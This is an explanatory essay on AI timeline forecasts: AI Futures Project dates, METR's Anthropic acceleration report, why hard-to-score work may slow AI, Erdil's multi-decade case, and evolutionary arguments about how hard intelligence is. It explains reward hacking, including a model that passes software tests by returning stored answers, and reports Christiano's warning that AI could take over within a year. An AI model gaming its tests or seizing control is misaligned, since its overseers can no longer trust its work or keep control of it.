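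Davidson's view of the second step, where experimental compute matters, changed only slightly. Progress had sped up although training computation had not grown faster, which is evidence against the idea that extra labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that an explosion is more likely than he had thought but "could still go either way".

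### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The model doesn't give a date for when AI takes over the research. The best-known attempt to give one is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027.

The first milestone on that path was a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that can use 5% of the company's computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers. On average, the agents must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

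The scenario was faster than most of the team expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. 2027 can be more likely than any other single year even if most of the probability is spread over the years after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

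*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, leaving aside any help from AI.

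By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q1 2026 timelines update* explains that he now expected the length of task AI can complete to double every 4 months, rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the length of task an automated coder would have to complete 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

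In August the group adopted a method that relies less on task lengths. It starts from the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster engineers write software with AI. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks the excess above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

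The result is sensitive to the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported in April that their coding was sped up by a factor of 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study had found a factor as low as 1.04, which would put the date in spring 2030, though METR thought this figure was biased downward.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

The next change, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

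METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This is a much larger effect than speeding up labour by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase in the short run.

They used several methods to turn this into a date:

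| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up reported by staff exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in general ability adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
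| Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate. Even at that rate, a superhuman AI researcher is likely by the end of 2027. The estimated date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the model's parameters.

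The labour method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues suspect that an exponential curve is too cautious, but also that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The third method extends the trend in an Anthropic graph that shows the share of the company's research tasks at each level of automation.

The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI ability. Recently, each additional point on the index has multiplied the speed-up of software research by a larger factor than the point before. If that factor keeps growing linearly and the staff reports of past speed-ups are accurate, the projected date for the superhuman AI researcher is December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the trend is steeper because all of the speed-up has come since then, and the projected date is July 2027.

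Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software feedback loop takes hold, so the superhuman AI researcher would have to arrive in 2027. That result assumes an acceleration that Davidson considers uncertain.

The last method is the only one in which Lifland and colleagues model in detail how automation changes the pace of research. It uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different parameter values. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median date in these runs was February 2027. That date is so early partly because AI in a typical run they kept already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Keeping only runs that also showed a 1.2-fold acceleration in May gave later dates, because growth between May and November was slower in those runs than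 in most of the others.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it might seem, because most of them depend on the same recent acceleration at one company. Lifland and colleagues also admit that even the most aggressive earlier version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Something unlikely may have happened, but the model may also be wrong, and restricting it to the few runs that match the new figure doesn't correct its other assumptions. The team looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the post might contain mistakes, though probably none that would undermine its main conclusions.

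### Other dates from November 2026

Other writers also gave early dates in November, but not always for the same event. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding. She called this the naive extrapolation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports two more predictions. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The two predictions are compatible because Christiano was estimating the earliest that humans might lose control, not when superintelligence becomes more likely than not, and the risk can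 be serious well before then.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

### What the view assumes

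For AI to become a superhuman researcher in 2027, the recent acceleration would have to be real, mostly due to AI, and likely to continue. AI would also have to develop good research taste soon, but it is still weaker at judgement, and it may take months to see whether a research direction is valuable.

This forecast doesn't require λ to exceed β. The research taste method, for instance, reaches 2027 without any further acceleration. The ratio affects what happens afterwards, but even if progress then slowed, the gains could be large. In a case Eth and Davidson calculated, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software still improved about thirtyfold in just under a year. Superintelligence could follow soon after research is automated if an improvement of that size were enough, or if the feedback were strong enough to keep progress accelerating. In either case, experimental compute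 and training time must not hold progress back too much.

The dates also depend on development continuing at full speed, and Lifland and colleagues hope it won't. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend). If their advice were followed, 2027 could pass without such a researcher, and the forecast would remain untested.

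Finally, an AI that excels at AI research would have to lead quickly to AI that excels at everything else. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model treats this step as one more research milestone, while people who expect a longer wait think it depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields.

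## The case for decades or longer

People who expect a longer wait usually accept that machines can match people eventually, and many expect AI to keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming. They doubt that it will soon do as well at managing a company or choosing which scientific question to spend the next five years on. Their main argument is that directed training is fast only where designers can score success easily, and nobody has a good, easy way to score this kind of work.

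Engineers must build a test that captures what they want an AI to do, and every run of the test uses resources. Evolution didn't need a separate test. Natural selection favored animals that left more surviving offspring in the real world, and there was no further goal that an animal could miss while doing well by that measure.

### Training on checkable answers

Suppose a company wants to improve a model's mathematics. Its engineers collect problems with known answers, and the model writes sixteen solutions to each one. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a mark of 1 if they match and 0 if not. If four of the sixteen are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then changes the weights to make the steps in right solutions slightly more likely and those in wrong ones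 slightly less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. Over many problems, habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a calculation or dropping an approach that isn't working, become more common.

The model has to solve a problem sometimes to learn from it, because if all sixteen solutions fail, every mark equals the average. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will succeed at least once in only 1.6% of batches of sixteen, so engineers start with easier problems.

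Marking also has to be quick, because training uses so many attempts. If a proof-checker takes ten seconds per attempt, a thousand processors can mark 8.6 million attempts a day. If an expert needs two days to judge a research paper properly, judging a million papers would take 8,000 experts a working year.

Training AI on long projects adds a delay that money can't remove. A company could run a thousand year-long projects at once, but each round of training depends on the results of the previous one, so ten rounds would take ten years. Each project also yields only one result to judge thousands of decisions by, and luck may have affected that result more than any single decision did.

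### When the score differs from the aim

A score that is easy to compute does harm if it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a model has ten hours to write a market analysis. The grader awards one point for each hour of research and two for each hour of work on presentation, because good presentation is easier to notice. The value of the analysis, however, equals the number of hours spent on research. A model that starts with eight hours of research and two of presentation scores 12. Each hour moved from research to presentation raises the score by one, so training continues to shift hours until the model does no research. By then the score has risen from 12 to 20, while the value of the analysis has fallen from eight to zero.

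AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. It happens on checkable tasks too. A model can pass a set of software tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Engineers can catch this with hidden tests, but they can't write them for a business strategy when they don't know which strategy is right. The efficiency of directed training makes the problem worse, because following a gradient raises a score by exploiting its flaws as readily as by making real improvements.

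Expert opinion isn't a reliable score either, even within AI research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A model trained on such decisions would learn partly from noise and partly from what impresses hurried reviewers.

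### From AI research to everything else

Much of AI research is easy to score. A researcher can measure how well a network predicts text, how fast a program runs, or how many problems a model solves. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while still mediocre at work that is harder to score.

Suppose that happens, and the owners of a superhuman AI researcher ask it for a system that can run a hospital better than anyone alive. It might design an excellent training method in an afternoon. But hospitals keep records for treatment and billing, which don't show what would have happened if the managers had decided differently. The AI researcher would need either new data, some of which might take years to collect, or a method that could learn the job from very little data.

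Tadepalli objects to using METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that superintelligence is near. He argues that faster AI research is no reason for someone to change their mind if they already expected AI progress to stall before it spread to other fields. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects broader superintelligence to follow quickly once a superhuman AI researcher exists, because people can use it to build better AI.

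Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-score tasks will hold AI back, but he says he hasn't thought about the question enough to argue for it. His point removes one reason to expect a quick transition but isn't evidence for a slow one.

The same problem could slow AI research itself, since parts of that work are also hard to score. Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter article, using Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

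overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 100, the result depends almost entirely on how much of the work stays slow:

| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

A doubling of the pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, is therefore compatible with very different futures. Half the work may have become almost instant while the other half never speeds up, or the doubling may be an early stage of a process that eventually automates everything. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether AI is improving at the slow half.

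### Erdil's twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, or roughly 2045. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen within ten years.

Erdil used revenue to estimate how close AI is to doing all remote work, because no test measures this. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home, and he put the worldwide figure at about $20 trillion. He treated that sum as the revenue AI would earn if it did all the work, and used the sales of the chip company NVIDIA to track growth. If those sales kept growing by the same percentage each year, they would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 NVIDIA's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace reaching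 $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considered the slower projection far too pessimistic and chose a curve between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

If revenue doubles every year, seven doublings take seven years. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% after each one, seven doublings take 26 years. Erdil's precedent for such a slowdown was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice more in the next 25 years.

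He reached a similar date by estimating computing power. He assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

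This comparison matters because Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in work like that of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. On tasks that human brains do well, the advantage might disappear at first. His calculation gives less weight to the possibility of AI becoming much faster and more intelligent than any person. If AI did, research in many fields could speed up long before there were enough chips to replace every office worker.

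Erdil also doubted that AI could cause an explosion by improving its own software. He thought a researcher's job was much messier than writing code and reasoning about results, that extra researchers would run short of experimental compute and data, and that many software improvements work only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong", but still gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips grew little.

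Part of this case now looks weaker. Erdil expected no substantial acceleration of algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's report suggests that AI has already caused such an acceleration at Anthropic, while most of the economy still depends on human workers. Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI, and the reported doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration that Erdil thought unlikely. Still, a large contribution from AI this early would count against Erdil's forecast. He had already shortened his timeline since *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, in which his median was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

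### Proofs and research papers

Recent results in mathematics fit the scoring argument but also show a limit of it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematics is close to ideal for directed training, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of success the argument predicts. But a proof that is easy to check can still be extremely hard to find, and mathematicians had been looking for this one since 1859. Finding such a long proof also requires choosing between approaches well before anyone can tell which will work. Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together, so it is unclear how much of that judgement came from the model. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that current AI can't contribute to original work. It is more defensible to claim that AI struggles to do such work where no program can check the result.

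Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make that claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which all three took part.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

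The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand about engineering problems had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve. Their first ideas also resembled those of the original authors. But they responded poorly to disappointing early results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six ideas on weak evidence within fourteen hours and then, with most of its time left, set out to argue that the method it was supposed to find couldn't exist. Neither agent spent half of its model budget.

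When the team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent again ran weak experiments and made no novel contribution. Unlike the earlier agent, it spent the $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the team published the reviews, which describe concrete faults. The human authors had months while the AI had six days, but the unspent budgets suggest that time wasn't the main constraint. The age of the models matters more. The team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

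Other evidence from 2026 shows a similar contrast. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take people years or even decades. But it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about double the author's earlier estimate.

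OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

A lack of easy tests probably doesn't explain all of AI agents' weaknesses. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), even though engineers can test such code by running and timing it.

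Measurements of longer and messier work are scarcer. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, but models have improved a lot since then. Most tests of automated AI research last less than six days, and the developer would probably release a better model before a six-month test ended. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares the reliance on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, and criticises even GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build. Researchers therefore know most about AI's progress on the tasks that are easiest to score.

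Sceptics have also been wrong recently. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. But code is easy to test, so rapid progress in coding is expected under the scoring argument. A similar reversal in management or experimental science would be much stronger evidence against that argument.

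### How the gap could close

Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may carry over to other work. Noticing a mistake or abandoning a bad plan is as useful in a negotiation as in algebra. Checking the final result can also teach a model to judge the earlier steps, such as which approaches tend to lead to a proof. Kirgis and colleagues found a small sign of this transfer. In trial runs with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its papers were too poor to send to the reviewers. With reasoning set to a very high level, the literature reviews and the writing improved. Companies train this reasoning largely on mathematics and code, so the training seems to help with work that can't be checked automatically, though not enough to produce an acceptable paper.

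Experts can grade work that no formula can score, and their grades don't have to be perfect. If a grader correctly tells good attempts from bad ones with probability q, and its errors are random, training needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many attempts as it would with a perfect grader. That is four times as many at 75% accuracy and 25 times as many at 60%. A company might be able to afford this for short tasks. Errors that all favour the same kind of bad work are more dangerous, because extra attempts only reinforce them.

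Other models could grade research much more cheaply than experts. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a second copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its verdicts as a training score. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To find out whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, someone would have to give them a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

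The agents responded less well to criticism. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. In their final reports, both cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient outside reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But these agents only received reviews. Training a model for thousands of rounds to please the same reviewers would push it much harder to exploit the reviewers' blind spots.

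AI researchers could also find ways to learn from less data. People show this is possible, since someone can become a good manager by learning from a few dozen projects, colleagues and other people's mistakes. If a superhuman AI researcher discovered learning rules as good as ours, much of the scoring problem would disappear. But finding them might take the kind of open-ended research that agents still do badly. Some of the search is still easy to score, because researchers can give two methods the same hundred examples and measure which one learns more. However, they can't be sure that a method that does well on short tasks will also learn to run a company from a few years of experience without trying it.

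### Slow ability and slow effect

People often combine the claim that superhuman AI is far away with the claim that AI will take a long time to change society. Kapoor and colleagues mainly defend the second claim. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology will.

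Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask whether this delay could be shortened by replacing some of the testing with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged.

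In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained "normal" technologies. They wrote that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Even if they are right, a superhuman AI could exist for years before most people noticed much difference in their work or health care.

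Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States at 2055 to 2060, roughly 10 to 15 years later. Even the earlier date partly depends on adoption, because his $20 trillion threshold is based on what customers pay for AI. The AI Futures Project's test for top-expert-dominating AI is instead based on which jobs a system could automate, whether or not customers pay for it. Its dates therefore differ from Erdil's partly because they measure different things, but the two also disagree about how soon AI will have the ability.

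Slow adoption could also delay superhuman ability. If AI can learn hard-to-score work only from experience in real companies, hospitals and laboratories, these institutions will have to adopt it before it can surpass the people who work there. Erdil's argument depends partly on this, since he thinks rapid progress needs data and computing power that only a broadly automated economy can supply. If AI can instead learn such work by transferring skills from other tasks, or from a few examples, a developer could build a superhuman system while most workplaces still operated much as they do now.

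## How hard intelligence is to find, for evolution and for engineers

The evolutionary argument for AI is much weaker if evolution produced human intelligence only through extraordinary luck, because engineers then can't infer much about their own chances from its success. Shulman and Bostrom compared two scenarios to examine this possibility. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life also produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, no smooth path exists, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

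We can't tell from our own existence whether evolution produces intelligence often or extremely rarely. In either case, every species able to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Similarly, a survey of only lottery winners wouldn't reveal the odds of winning. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only those who came to exist can make the observation.

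### Two arguments with a shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of arguing from human evolution to AI. One, the *argument from problem difficulty*, is that if blind search found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method of their own. It depends on the premise that a problem evolution could solve without much luck is not extremely difficult for engineers.

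The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies less on the engineers' ingenuity. They would imitate natural selection on a computer by generating many candidate programs, keeping the best, varying them and repeating the process. Computers must be fast enough to repeat the selection that produced us on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom judged a straightforward simulation far out of reach, so the argument depends on how much more efficient engineers can make the search.

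Both arguments also depend on the premise that human-level intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If Hard Intelligence is true, simulating the history of life on one Earth-like planet would almost certainly produce no intelligent species, and getting one would require simulating an absurd number of planets.

Engineers might still succeed if this shared premise is false. Evolution had no example to copy, whereas engineers can study working brains and train models on human-written text, and a design that is nearly impossible to find can still be fairly easy to imitate. But anyone who makes this argument is no longer arguing from evolution and needs separate evidence that imitation works.

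### Reasoning from one's own existence

How much the selection effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules but not the result, and you find that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

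Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Suppose that group is everyone God created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only ten people in a thousand are, or 1%. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

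Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. You multiply the probability of each possible world by the number of people in it who could be you, given what you know. Before you see your room number, 10 people could be you if the coin landed heads and 1,000 if it landed tails, so tails is a hundred times as likely. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, 10 people could be you in either case, so the odds are even again.

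| | Probability of heads before you know your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The rooms could instead be planets. Suppose the universe has a million planets with life, and intelligence evolves either on all of them or on just one. With intelligent species as the reference class, every observer in either universe lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so under SSA, finding yourself on such a planet leaves the odds unchanged. Under SIA, the odds in favor of the universe with a million intelligent species increase by a factor of a million.

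With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, SIA outweighs almost any other evidence. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by 10²⁴ to one, someone who accepts SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

SIA therefore removes most of the objection from luck, but it has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. SIA also favours the hypothesis that we are computer simulations, if an advanced civilisation could run enough of them. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such strong conclusions from almost no observation may seem objectionable.

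SIA also does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more intelligent species but fewer that arose as late as ours. Someone who accepts SIA might therefore expect intelligence to evolve fairly reliably, but only after billions of years.

People who use SSA without SIA have to look at the evolutionary record, where they can learn most from abilities that our existence did not depend on. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it evolves either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Since humans could have evolved without bats or dolphins, finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

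### Intelligence outside the human line

Humans could still have evolved if the octopuses and birds that Moravec described had stayed simple. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with octopuses to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as tiny and wormlike. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate visually. Crows use deception to protect their food stores. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that considers elephants' abilities comparable to those of non-human great apes.

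Coombs and Trestman (2025) argue in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* that complex brains and cognition arose independently in vertebrates, cephalopods (such as octopuses) and arthropods (such as insects and crabs). They link this trend to a small set of pivotal traits that each group acquired. If they are right, complex brains may evolve fairly easily once a group has those traits, but the traits could still be rare.

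These cases are strong evidence that evolution didn't need an extremely unlikely event to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's learning, memory and tool use. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the path to human intelligence. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution can't extend to the human level, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess without being a useful starting point for a program that runs a business.

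All these animals also share a common ancestor, and so share whatever luck its evolution required. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once, so evolving them could have been arbitrarily hard. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from their common ancestor. Some obscure feature of that ancestor may likewise have made later intelligence possible.

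Evolution's luck matters to engineers only if they have to reproduce the lucky feature. A favourable climate or an absence of meteor impacts can help a species survive without making intelligence easier to design. A hidden property of real neurons would be a bigger problem. But current neural networks use much simpler units and can already prove hard theorems, so engineers evidently don't need every property of real neurons to automate some of the work people do by thinking.

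No other living species has reached the human level, but this does not by itself show that the last stretch was hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans took over as the dominant tool-user and drove many species to extinction, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, all our closest human relatives. If other intelligent species do the same, most of them will be alone at their level even where the last stretch is easy.

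### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence, and the physicist Brandon Carter thought it suggested that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a technological species, and Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why the expected time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were far shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared much earlier. If it were far longer, most planets would run out of time, but observers on the few successful ones would still find that intelligence had evolved before the deadline. Carter concluded that the expected time is probably far longer than a planet's habitable lifetime.

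His conclusion depends heavily on how long you initially think intelligence could take. Suppose you spread your belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10⁶ to 10²⁰ years. Removing everything below 10⁹ leaves eleven, ten of them above 10¹⁰ years, so the probability that intelligence takes far longer than Earth has is about 91%. If you had capped the range at 10¹² years, the same reasoning would give 67%. Someone who accepts SIA would reject both figures, because very long times mean very few observers.

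Carter and the economist Robin Hanson also used timing to put an upper limit on how many lucky events there could have been. They define a *hard step* as one whose expected time is longer than the whole habitable period. Hanson's analogy is a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, without remembering failed combinations. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one success Hanson describes, the locks take about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable by their short times, but the other three take about equally long, although the last is a hundred times as hard as the third.

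This happens because the chance of opening a very hard lock is tiny and nearly constant throughout the hour. Making the lock harder means fewer people succeed, but it barely changes when those who succeed open it. With n hard locks, their openings fall at random points in the hour, so each hard lock takes 1/(n + 1) of the hour on average, and the same average time is left at the end. This holds even for a lock with an expected time of a million years.

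The time left over is therefore a clue to the number of hard steps. If Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, a fifth was left when humans appeared. The chance that a successful planet has at least that much left is 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets with at least a fifth of their time left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
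| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The model allows for seven hard steps but not a hundred. Carter, who assumed that Earth would remain habitable for much longer, put the limit at three. The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. If there were seven and the last has just happened, the other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 1%, whether the split was six million years ago, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, or eight million.

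This counts against the idea that language, planning and abstract thought each needed a separate, very improbable step. But it limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the timing.

Shulman and Bostrom mention another kind of bad luck that we can't detect from the timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and most designs can't develop into human-level brains. Planets that happened to get a good design would have an ordinary-looking history, and the others would have no observers intelligent enough to study theirs. Engineers could also settle on a design that can't reach human level, but they can start again.

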